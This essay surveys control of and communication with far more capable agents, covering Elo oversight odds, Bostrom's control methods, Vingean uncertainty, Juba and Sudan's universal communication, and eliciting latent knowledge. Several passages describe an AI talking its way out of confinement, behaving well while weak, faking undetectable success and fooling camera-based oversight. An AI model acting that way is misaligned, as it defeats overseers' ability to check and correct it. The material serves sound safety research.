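# Communication and control between agents of very unequal capability

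## What a capability gap is and why it makes control difficult

A capability gap is the difference between two agents in what they can compute, what they know and how well they plan against an opponent. The question of how to handle such a gap comes up mostly in work on advanced AI, where the stronger agent is an AI system and the weaker party is the people or lesser AI systems that have to deal with it. The weaker party wants answers, designs and other work from the stronger agent. It also wants to know that the answers are true, and to be able to stop the work if it goes wrong.

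People often rely on others who are more skilled or better informed. A patient cannot judge a surgeon's technique, and a shareholder knows far less about a company than its manager does. Second opinions and audits make these relationships tolerable because the patient can consult another surgeon and the shareholder an accountant, each about as able as the person being checked. If an AI system were more capable than every human, no human could provide this kind of check. Other AI systems perhaps could, but they would raise the same doubts.

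### Three kinds of gap

Computing power is the amount of reasoning an agent can do in the time it has. Two copies of a chess program differ only in computing power when one runs on a faster machine. A gap in information exists when one side has seen something the other has not. A card player who has glimpsed the opponent's hand has an advantage without being any cleverer. Strategic skill is the ability to choose well while someone else is working against the choice. A beginner loses to a grandmaster even though both can see every piece and have the same time on the clock.

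The boundary between computing power and skill is blurred. A machine that could search every possible line of a chess game would need no other talent for chess, but it is harder to say whether speed turns into skill in general. In *Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would arrive at any human insight. Nobody has tested this intuition, but the gaps are still worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. More time or a faster computer narrows a gap in computing power, and access to records narrows a gap in information. These remedies do little for the chess beginner, who needs another strong player to point out the trap.

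### Putting a number on skill

The best-known measure of strategic skill comes from chess. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised a rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. Each player has a number, and only the difference between two numbers matters. If one side trails by D points, its expected score in a game is

p = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a draw counts as half a win. At D = 0 this gives one half. At D = 400 the power of ten is 10, so p = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A side 200 points behind can expect 24 per cent, and a side 800 points behind about 1 per cent. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker side by ten.

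Control usually requires a guard to stop more than one attempt, and the chance of stopping them all falls with each attempt. Suppose an agent tries ten times to get past a guard, each attempt is independent of the others, and the agent needs to succeed only once. A guard 400 points ahead of the agent stops each attempt with probability 10/11, but has only a 39 per cent chance of stopping all ten. If the guard is 400 points behind, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of stopping even two in a row.

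The formula summarises results in one game among one pool of players, so a chess rating carries no information about poker. Skill at a game also need not keep rising with general ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to AI systems that guard stronger ones. It modelled skill as flat below one level of general ability, where a player cannot play at all, and flat again above a higher level, where more ability does not help.

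### Real gaps are uneven

A single rating also doesn't show how the gap varies from task to task. Present AI systems are far ahead of most people at some tasks and behind them at others that look trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

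The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of the questions right on a single try. The Google researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and measured how often a model was consistently right across repeated tries and the whole family. By that standard, the five models averaged 85.8 per cent. Each could solve every family at least some of the time, so they seldom lacked the ability. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

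The exam concentrates on known weak spots, because a question could seed a family only if at least one of five models had already got it wrong in four tries. These figures therefore don't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks. They do show that the weak spots exist in models closely related to ones that, as Kelly and colleagues note, have reached gold-medal level in the top university programming contest.

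Whether an AI system's uneven abilities help the weaker party depends on which tasks the system does badly. A model that miscounts mugs may still find the flaw in a firewall, and the people guarding the firewall can't choose which of these abilities they face. The model's mistakes also hurt them when they rely on one AI system to check another. These weaknesses may also disappear as AI improves. MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement by a research institute that expects superintelligence built with current methods to lead to human extinction, predicts that weak AI systems will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, but that strong ones will fall well outside the human range.

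### From Good to Bostrom

The worry about control is about as old as the idea of a machine that improves on its makers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) argued that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The first would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is a demanding condition because people would rely on the stronger agent for advice on how to restrain it, and would have to judge that advice despite being less capable.

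Vinge quoted this passage nearly three decades later and thought that Good had passed over the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman devices, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with a narrow data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. One hour of their time is about 114 years of yours. Sooner or later, he argued, you would come up with a way out. The argument is strong if the jailer has to react to what the prisoner does, because a jailer who takes an hour to notice something gives the prisoner about a century to prepare the next step. It is weaker if the house is well built, because thinking faster helps the prisoner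 escape only if there is a way out or someone on the other end of the link can be talked into opening the door.

Vinge also considered building rules into the machine itself. He thought any rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted rival, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these two approaches the names that most later writers use. Capability control limits what an agent can do, by confining it, keeping it weak, or setting tripwires that switch it off when it does something forbidden. Motivation selection shapes what the agent wants, for instance by writing down its goals directly or by giving it only modest ones. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom does not think developers can trust a system just because they have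 seen it behave well, since an agent with hostile aims has good reason to behave well while it is weak. A summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, adds that whichever method people choose, they have to put it in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may hold an advantage that nobody can reverse.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

A gap in skill leaves the weaker side only partly ignorant. This partial ignorance is called Vingean uncertainty, after a difficulty Vinge had as a writer. He tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

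Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. That player can still be nearly certain that Deep Blue will win. As the machine gets stronger, the player becomes more confident that it will win, but less confident about which move it will make next.

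It seems odd that an observer can predict Deep Blue's win without predicting its moves, since the moves determine the result. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary second machine, RandomBlue. Before each turn, the observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make. If there are twenty legal moves and the observer has no idea which it will choose, each gets 5 per cent. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities. On any given turn, the observer has the same expectations about both machines' moves, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, whereas one by Deep Blue probably means that it has found something the observer missed.

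When a supervisor approves a strong agent's actions one by one, each action may look unremarkable, or strange in a way that could be either a mistake or brilliant. Knowing the probability of each action does not show the supervisor where the actions lead together. Blocking an action is not enough by itself, because the agent may find another way to reach its goal. MIRI points out that Stockfish, today's leading chess program, never gives up its goal of winning but changes its plans at once when an opponent obstructs them.

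There are two exceptions. The first is a domain simple and closed enough, such as noughts and crosses, that the weaker player may already know the best play, in which case no opponent can do anything superhuman. The second is an agent whose goal is unknown. We can be confident that Deep Blue will win because we know it plays to win. Without knowing an agent's goal, we can be much less confident about what it will achieve, but we may still be able to infer something. In Arbital's example, an engineer who studied the pipes and cables of an alien machine could still infer that it moves energy efficiently for some purpose.

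### Control, oversight and delegation

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, two terms that are often used interchangeably. Control is operational. It acts before or during an event and aims to prevent failure, like the limits an engineer programs into a fuel injector. Oversight works either at the level of policy and governance or after the event, and it usually aims to detect failures, repair them or deter future ones. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm needs control behind it, because detecting a problem is of little use without a way to stop it. The AI literature also uses the term more loosely, with "scalable oversight" covering any method meant to let a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system's work correctly, during training as well as after.

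Control and oversight both have preconditions that a capability gap makes harder to meet. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a human who can judge on the spot. A faster agent leaves no time for the human to judge, and a more skilful one finds actions that the limits don't cover. Oversight needs a supervisor who understands the system well enough to recognise a failure. Manheim and Homewood distinguish errors that a reviewer misses through carelessness, which a second review may catch, from errors that the reviewer lacks the understanding to see, which more reviews of the same sort will not catch.

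Economists have studied a milder version of this situation for decades as the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent who may have other interests and who knows things the principal does not. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies this model to AI and identifies its main difficulties. Hidden information means the principal cannot fully assess the agent before hiring it. Hidden action means she cannot observe whether the agent is serving her interests once it is at work. If she could see everything, she could in theory write a contract that makes even a selfish agent serve her well.

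Hidden action can make careful work more expensive to buy. Suppose an owner hires a builder she cannot watch. Careful work takes effort that the builder values at 10 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while careless work takes no effort and succeeds half the time. The owner offers a bonus b for success. The builder takes care only if 0.9b − 10 is at least 0.5b, so the bonus must be at least 25. A bonus of 25 gets her careful work, but she pays 22.5 on average for effort she could have bought for 10 if she could see it.

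Now suppose the builder is clever enough to fake a success that the owner cannot tell from a real one, and that faking costs 5. Faking earns the builder b − 5 every time, while careful work earns only 0.9b − 10 on average. Faking is better at every size of bonus, and a bigger bonus widens the difference. The basic model assumes that the principal can recognize success, and a large enough gap in skill makes that assumption false.

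AI also differs from the human case in where the agent's goals come from, and the sources disagree about this. LaCroix holds that an artificial agent has no values of its own, only the objective people program into it, so conflict arises because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. MIRI thinks modern training produces a system whose goals may have little to do with the objective its developers chose. On that view, the agent's goals are themselves hidden information, and a better-written objective would not reveal them.

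### Hard problems with easy checks

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it, which helps the weaker party. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they need, makes this difference precise.

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.
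- NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a completed sudoku grid. Whether every such problem is also quick to solve is still unknown.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time, such as deciding which player can force a win in the board game Hex on a board of any size. Most researchers believe that it is far larger than P.

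Someone who solves a sudoku can show the completed grid, which is easy to check. A winning strategy for a large game of Hex is harder to show, because a list of the right replies to every possible line of play would be too long to read. An interactive proof avoids the need for such a list. A weak verifier asks unpredictable questions of a powerful prover it does not trust, and accepts the claim only if the answers are consistent in a way they almost never would be if the claim were false.

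### What the weaker party has to find out

Suppose an AI system gives a government a plan for rebuilding the national electricity grid and assures it that the plan is safe. The engineers have to work out what the plan means, and defining its terms won't be enough if the design rests on concepts that no engineer has. They also have to find out whether the assurance is true, and there may be no quick way to check. They need to know what the system is trying to achieve, because a plan that meets every stated requirement could also serve some other purpose. And since the work will take years, during which the country will come to depend on the system, they have to ask what will make the system keep its commitments.

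## Communicating with no shared language

The engineers can at least read the AI system's plan for the electricity grid, because the system wrote it in their language. Communication is harder when the two sides have no words in common. The weaker party can't ask what a message means, so it needs another way to tell whether it has understood.

In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language for radio messages to beings on other planets. A reply from so far away would take very long to arrive, so the recipient had to be able to learn the vocabulary from the message alone. The message begins with numbers, using five pulses for the number five. To introduce a signal for "equals", the sender puts it between one pulse and one pulse, then between five and five, and so on through many examples. Freudenthal believed that any sufficiently "humanlike" recipient would work out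 what the signal meant. The message could then build up to physics and even simple stories.

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, the computer scientists Juba and Sudan (2007) object that "humanlike" covers many assumptions about the recipient. Each of Freudenthal's examples of "equals" also fits "is no greater than" or "is within ten of". Humans settle on "equals" because it is obvious to them, but nobody knows how many examples would make it obvious to a different kind of mind. Juba and Sudan studied a conversation instead of a one-way broadcast, so that the recipient could test a guess about what the sender means. They call the sender Alice and the recipient Bob.

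### A mistake that neither speaker notices

Suppose Alice and Bob speak different languages, and a translator gives them rules for converting one into the other. Someone then alters the rules so that "left" and "right" are swapped, along with "clockwise" and "counter-clockwise" and every other pair that would expose the change. The conversation still makes sense to both of them, and they may never find out unless they can point to an object they both see.

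The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that the problem is general, because people's speech and behavior never single out one correct translation. *Compatibility among Diversity* (Juba, 2013) concludes that Bob can't always learn Alice's codebook. Claude Shannon's theory of communication doesn't help either, since it deals only with whether the symbols arrive intact. Sudan (2009), in *Universal Semantic Communication*, describes copying a presentation to a new laptop. Every bit arrived, but the slides no longer looked right.

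Since Bob can't detect the swap, Juba and Sudan argue that he has to count a conversation as successful if he can't tell it from a successful one. This rule alone would be too generous, because Bob can't tell one silent Alice from another either, and silence isn't a success. They therefore ask what Bob wants from the conversation. The swap does no harm if he wants to know whether a number is prime, but it does if he wants to know which way to turn a valve. In that case, he will notice the mistake when the valve stays shut.

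### Helpful Alices and universal Bobs

In the original version of the theory, Bob wants the answer to a yes-or-no question that is too hard for him. He can run only fast algorithms, which may use random coin tosses, while Alice has unlimited computing power. For example, he might have a position in the game Hex, on a huge board, and want to know whether the first player can force a win.

Some Alices cannot help any Bob. Juba and Sudan call Alice helpful if some possible Bob, with the same limits as ours, could get the right answer from her at least two-thirds of the time, whatever messages she has received before. (By asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer, he can get as close to certainty as he likes.) The condition about earlier messages excludes an Alice who secretly tosses a coin before each reply and reverses her answer when it lands heads. A listener who knew the tosses could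 learn everything from her, but to Bob her replies are random. It also excludes an Alice who stops helping once she has received a meaningless message, which matters because Bob will send her many of them.

A universal Bob is a single strategy that succeeds with every helpful Alice. He must finish in polynomial time, the standard that defines P, though the exact limit may depend on which Alice he meets. With any Alice, helpful or hostile, he must give a wrong answer no more than a third of the time.

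### Trying one interpreter after another

Bob's method relies on interactive proofs, with Bob as the verifier and Alice as the prover. Hex is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, meaning that a computer can quickly convert any other PSPACE problem into a question about a Hex position. Working out the prover's best replies is a PSPACE problem, so Alice can serve as the prover even if she answers only questions about Hex.

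Bob lists every possible interpreter, starting with the shortest. An interpreter here is a program that turns a Hex position into messages for Alice and reads her replies as a yes or a no. He then proceeds as follows:

1. Take the next interpreter on the list and guess an answer to the original question, say "yes".
2. Run an interactive proof of that guess. Recast each of the verifier's questions as a Hex position, and use the interpreter to put it to Alice.
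3. Repeat the proof many times. If most of the runs succeed, accept the guess and stop.
4. Otherwise, test the guess "no" in the same way.
5. If both guesses fail, set the interpreter aside and move on.

Some interpreters would run forever, so Bob works in rounds. In the first round he gives the first interpreter one step of computing time. In the second round he gives it two steps and the second interpreter one, and so on, so every interpreter eventually gets as much time as it needs. Meanwhile, he runs a slow brute-force search that eventually finds the answer even if Alice never helps.

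If Alice is helpful, some interpreter on the list works, and once Bob gives it enough time, the proof of the true answer succeeds. The wrong interpreters only waste his time. They garble Alice's replies, but no set of replies is likely to make the proof of a false claim succeed. Juba and Sudan proved that Bob can decide any problem in PSPACE this way, with the help of an Alice whose language he doesn't know. He can use her replies for this one purpose without necessarily learning her language, so he may still have left and right the wrong way round.

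### Why misunderstanding and distrust have the same limit

If Bob both understood and trusted Alice, he could ask her and get the answer to any problem she can solve, including problems far outside PSPACE. Earlier work on interactive proofs had shown that a Bob who understands Alice but doesn't trust her can decide the problems in PSPACE and no others. Juba and Sudan's Bob may have no reason to distrust Alice, but he can't understand her, and they proved that he can't decide problems outside PSPACE either.

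Suppose first that Bob's method is reliable with every Alice, including liars. Then a computer can solve the problem without Alice. It searches the conversations Bob might have for the replies most likely to bring him to a verdict in time. Bob is usually right whoever sends the replies, so the verdict he is most likely to reach with them is the answer. The calculation may take extremely long, but it needs only a polynomial amount of memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE.

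Suppose that a lying Alice can fool Bob about one question, and that his longest message in that conversation has 500 characters. Juba and Sudan construct a new Alice who replies to every message of up to 500 characters exactly as the liar would. If a message opens with 501 zeros, she ignores the zeros and answers the rest honestly. This Alice counts as helpful, because a Bob who knew about the zeros would get the truth from her. Our Bob never sends them, so she fools him. Bob may be unable to tell a helpful stranger from a liar, so a method that works with every helpful stranger has to be safe against liars too.

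The argument depends on Bob knowing very little. It assumes that if he might meet a certain Alice, he might also meet a version of her who speaks through any quick, reversible code. If he could rule out most of these codes in advance, he would have fewer lying versions of Alice to guard against.

### The price of trying everything

If the shortest interpreter that works is k bits long, Bob may need about 2^k attempts to find it, because there are 2^k programs of that length. For 20 bits that is about a million attempts, which is easy for a computer. For 100 bits it is about 10^30, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion attempts per second. A hundred bits is only about a dozen letters of ordinary text, and a real printer driver is thousands of times longer.

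Bob still counts as fast under the theorem because the interpreter stays the same length however large the Hex board gets. The 10^30 attempts are therefore a constant, and constants don't affect whether a running time is polynomial. In practice, though, 10^30 attempts are far too many for Bob to make.

Even a cleverer Bob can't always avoid the search. Juba and Sudan show this with an Alice who ignores every message that doesn't begin with a secret password of k bits. She is helpful, since a Bob who knows the password gets everything he wants. Until Bob guesses the password, he gets no reply and learns only that his last attempt was wrong. If he could reliably answer hard questions without having time to try most of the passwords, he would often be answering them without Alice's help. He could then solve the hardest problems in PSPACE quickly on his own, which most researchers believe is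 impossible.

The search does not get easier if Alice is less powerful. Juba and Sudan also consider an Alice who computes no faster than Bob but knows something that lets her solve a fraction of his problems. Solutions to these problems are easy to check. Bob can look for a pair of translators, one for his problems and one for her solutions. The running time of Juba and Sudan's method again grows exponentially with the length of the translators. If public-key encryption is secure, no method can keep the running time polynomial in every such case.

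### How shared beliefs reduce the cost

A secret password keeps strangers out on purpose, whereas most people who build a printer or a website want others to be able to use it. Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, therefore ask how quickly Bob can get through to an Alice who wants to be easy to talk to. They give Alice a belief about who will approach her, which assigns a probability to each possible way of addressing her. Bob has a belief of the same form about the ways that a typical Alice would understand. The agreement between his belief P and her belief Q is

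α = Σ min{P(u), Q(u)},

where the sum runs over every possible way u of talking to Alice. Identical beliefs give α = 1, and beliefs with nothing in common give α = 0.

Bob draws interpreters at random according to his belief instead of going down the list in order. Suppose he thinks 1,000 interpreters are equally likely, Alice is ready for 1,000 interpreters with equal probability, and ten are in both sets. Then α = 10 × 1/1000 = 1/100. If only those ten work, one draw in a hundred succeeds, and Bob needs a hundred draws on average, whether the interpreters are 20 bits long or 20,000. In general, his running time is polynomial in 1/α and in the time needed by the users Alice expects.

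If Bob can't choose between two theories of what Alice would find natural, he can give each half the weight, which slows him down by only a constant factor. If he has no theory and spreads his belief over every program, α is roughly 2^−k when Alice expects one particular interpreter k bits long, so the slowdown is again exponential in k.

Bob now needs the right beliefs. Printers that use the PostScript format expect a file to begin with a fixed string of characters. This string is technically a password, but an engineer with a background similar to the designer's will know or guess it. A mind with a very different history might find different strings natural. *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* (Juba and Vempala, 2011) shows that some common ground is necessary. If Bob can't tell the Alices in a class apart, he can communicate efficiently with all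 of them only if there is a single belief under which they are all easy to talk to.

Juba and Vempala also found that Bob can learn quickly from his mistakes if he finds out right after each message whether it worked, and if a very simple rule for choosing messages is enough. One such rule compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Bob can learn it with a number of mistakes that is polynomial in the length of its description. Few kinds of rule are simple enough, but more detailed feedback, such as how far off a message was, may extend the method.

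### From hard questions to any goal

Most conversations have a purpose other than solving a hard problem. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) began to extend the theory to goals of any kind, and *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) gave it a general form. The extended theory adds an environment, which is everything outside the two speakers that Bob may want to change or learn about. An imaginary referee watches the environment and decides whether Bob has achieved his goal. If Bob wants a printed page, the referee looks at the page, and it doesn't matter whether Bob and the printer attach the same meaning to their messages.

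Bob can't always see what the referee sees, so he needs his own test of whether he is making progress. Goldreich and colleagues call this sensing. The test must be safe, meaning that he can rely on a positive result, and viable, meaning that some way of talking to Alice produces one. A test that always gives the same result can't have both properties. In Juba's example, Bob directs a robot to carry a package to a part of a warehouse that his sensors can't see. His sensing is still viable if he can have the obstruction removed or get another robot to signal that the package has arrived. In the Hex example, the interactive proof serves as Bob's sensing.

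The main theorem of Goldreich and colleagues is that sensing is enough for any goal. If Bob has a test that is safe and viable with every Alice he might meet, a single strategy achieves the goal with all of them. He again tries one interpreter after another, keeping each as long as the test comes out well. Alice no longer needs more computing power than Bob. She may have less, but have something else he lacks, such as ink and paper.

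Sensing is also necessary for a goal that Bob has to achieve once, because a strategy that reliably succeeds must eventually stop, and its stopping is a dependable sign of success. For an endless series of tasks, Goldreich and colleagues count Bob as successful if he fails only a finite number of times. He can achieve some of these goals without feedback, but he might fail a million times first, and he would never know that the failures were over. With good enough sensing, he can put a limit on the number of failures.

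### When Alice has aims of her own

The theory protects Bob well against lies about anything he can test. Goldreich and colleagues extended the argument about disguised liars to goals in general, showing that if a sufficiently strong test is safe with every helpful Alice, it is safe with every Alice. An Alice who wants Bob to believe something false about Hex can succeed only by luck, and Bob can make her success as unlikely as he wants by repeating the proof.

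But Bob can't make Alice help. If she stays silent, he has only his brute-force search, which is hopeless on a large board. She can also answer only the questions whose answers suit her, so although the answers Bob accepts will almost certainly be right, she chooses which ones he learns. And his test covers only the goal he has set. If a hundred bridge designs would pass, Alice can give him the one that serves her best, and a referee who looks only at the bridge's strength will count it as a success.

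Goldreich and colleagues consider two parties who each have a goal, for instance when a server wants payment for its help. Each can use a universal strategy for its own goal, and both succeed if each strategy also helps the other side. They call this "no free lunch", since each party still has to choose a strategy that helps the other. They consider only goals that the two sides can achieve together, so the result doesn't cover cases where one party can get what it wants only at the other's expense.

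Trial and error can also be dangerous, because Bob sends messages he doesn't understand to someone who may act on them. The theorem for endless tasks assumes that he can still reach his goal from whatever state his failures leave behind. That is true if he only wastes fifty sheets of printer paper, but not if one wrong instruction could blow up a chemical plant, and Bob has no guarantee of finding the right interpreter before he sends that instruction.

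For some goals, Bob also has nothing to test. In the Turing test, one of Juba and Sudan's examples, Bob has to decide which of two partners is the human and which is the computer. The right answer depends on what the partners are, and their messages may not reveal it. In other cases the evidence arrives too late. A patient who must decide today whether to take a drug can't wait thirty years to see its effects.

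A designer can sometimes supply the missing feedback. Juba considers a device that has to keep working after the internet changes the format of its data packets. The basic internet protocol provides no confirmation, so the device can't tell whether it has guessed the new format correctly. TCP, which usually runs on top of that protocol, can confirm that a packet arrived, and a short tag computed from each message lets the receiver check that it decoded the message correctly. How long the tag must be depends on how complicated the format change might be, and Juba assumes that a short patch can turn the old format into the new one. Without some limit on how different the other side's language might be, no fixed tag length could rule out every wrong reading.

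## Understanding concepts and reasoning that the weaker party lacks

Trial and error can find an interpreter only if one exists. The stronger agent may describe the world in concepts the weaker party doesn't have, and then even a fluent conversation can leave out what matters most. Researchers call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and properties an agent uses to describe the world.

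Some mismatches between a person's concepts and an AI system's are harmless. A person might track a diamond's location using a few broad options, such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country", while the system records what is at every point in space. A simple program can find the diamond among the points and report the matching option. Translation is harder if the system predicts events from principles about whole societies that don't include what any individual believes. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worry most about messy mismatches, in which the system's internal quantities are neither finer nor coarser versions of human concepts and may have no short explanation.

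It is unclear how often the stronger party will use concepts or reasoning that the weaker party lacks. *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* (Bennett, 2021) argues that people work out what others mean by finding a reason for their behaviour, which requires similar urges and experiences. A non-human mind may act for reasons that no person would think of. Its messages could also look like random noise, because the better a sender compresses a signal, the fewer patterns remain in it.

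Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give evidence on the other side. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and different networks largely converge on the same ones. Evidence from chess partly supports both views. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts such as control of the centre in a grandmaster-level network. The early layers encoded these concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which account for the network's superior play.

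### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and his co-authors at the Alignment Research Center illustrate the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch through a camera but can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a clever thief.

The system's predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. The actions may be far too complicated for anyone to follow. If a sequence lets a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond, the video looks just as good as if the diamond were safe.

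The owner could install more cameras, but the system would then search for plans that look good on all of them. The system's own predictor may be a better source of information. To predict that the camera will show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must account for someone tampering with the camera, so the fact the owner needs is somewhere in its calculations. Getting the system to report such facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

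The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in cases they can't judge.

### Two reporters with the same score

Training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

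| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | A diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the third case, and people can't label that case correctly because they believe the diamond is still there. Suppose the training set has 10,000 questions from the first two cases, all with correct labels. Both reporters get every question right, so the honest one scores no higher, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

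Mistakes in the labels would lead training to favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If the thief fooled the labellers in 50 of the 10,000 cases, the simulator would still match every label, because it repeats their mistakes, while the direct translator would match only 9,950. The simulator's answers need not be intended to deceive anyone, since they are just the kind that training rewarded. But if the system then uses those answers to choose its plans, plans that fool people will again score well.

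### Labels from someone who knows more

One remedy is to get the labels from someone who knows what really happened. A trusted operator runs the vault's machinery by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes down the true answer.

Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator uses number 9. The observers think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, find no sign of them, and conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observers gets this question wrong, while a direct translator gets it right, so training can now distinguish between them.

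The counterexample is a better simulator, a reporter that checks for all hundred weaknesses as a very thorough person would. It could find number 9 and so answer every training question as well as the direct translator does. But if the system later found an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows, the simulator would miss it, because it is still limited to human concepts.

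The natural reply is to improve the humans by having AI assistants teach the operator new science, so that the training set can include more advanced attacks. But training a network to predict something may take much less work than producing an explanation that people can follow, so the predictor could stay ahead of anything people could practically be taught. People could instead search directly for whatever model of the world predicts best and adopt it as their own. In the worst case, this model has no element corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it could predict the video but not say whether the diamond was gone, because the ontology mismatch would now be between their new model and their old concepts.

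Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising reporters for how much computation they use. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a direct translator may be able to look up the answer, while a simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning from scratch. This advantage could disappear if the predictor's model is enormous and the human reasoning is fairly easy, but they left open whether a clever choice of training questions could preserve it.

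They count a method as a failure if they can describe one plausible case that defeats it, even an unlikely one. The counterexamples therefore don't show that a reporter trained on easy questions would be dishonest in practice. Christiano put the chance that a solution for every case exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. Nearly four years later, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that the mathematics needed to guarantee that two agents' concepts match was still missing, and proposed a first piece of it.

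### When a concept is sure to carry over

Their theory concerns latents, which are variables that an agent uses to explain its observations without observing them directly. The bias of a coin, meaning its probability of landing heads, is an example. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations about which both agents make the same predictions, and let Λ be a latent that one of them uses. There are two conditions:

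- Mediation: for an agent that knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. Suppose the weaker party and the stronger agent each have a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that the weaker party is guaranteed to be able to calculate its latent from any such latent the stronger agent might have if and only if the weaker party's latent is natural.

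To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose the stronger agent knows the value of its own latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. These are also always equal, because each is the weaker party's latent. Independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so the stronger agent's latent must determine the weaker party's.

Redundancy is also necessary. The stronger agent might use all of X₁ as its latent, which trivially satisfies mediation. The weaker party's latent must then follow from X₁ alone. The stronger agent might instead use X₂, so the weaker party's latent must also follow from X₂ alone.

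Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the coin is tossed in two batches of 1,000. If you know the bias, seeing the first batch doesn't help you predict the second, and either batch gives nearly the same estimate of the bias. The bias is therefore close to a natural latent. The number of heads in the first batch satisfies mediation, because it captures all the information the first batch holds about the second, but it is not close to a natural latent because nobody can work it out exactly from the second batch. An agent that knows only that the bias is 0.6 would guess 600 heads and often be off by 15 or more.

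The theorem tolerates small errors, which matters because real concepts rarely meet its conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell calculated one such error for a cruder concept, whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. The same side is nearly always more common in the second batch, unless the coin is almost fair. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's more common side, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, an agent that knows the bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common. The translation works in only one direction, because knowing that heads was more common doesn't reveal whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9.

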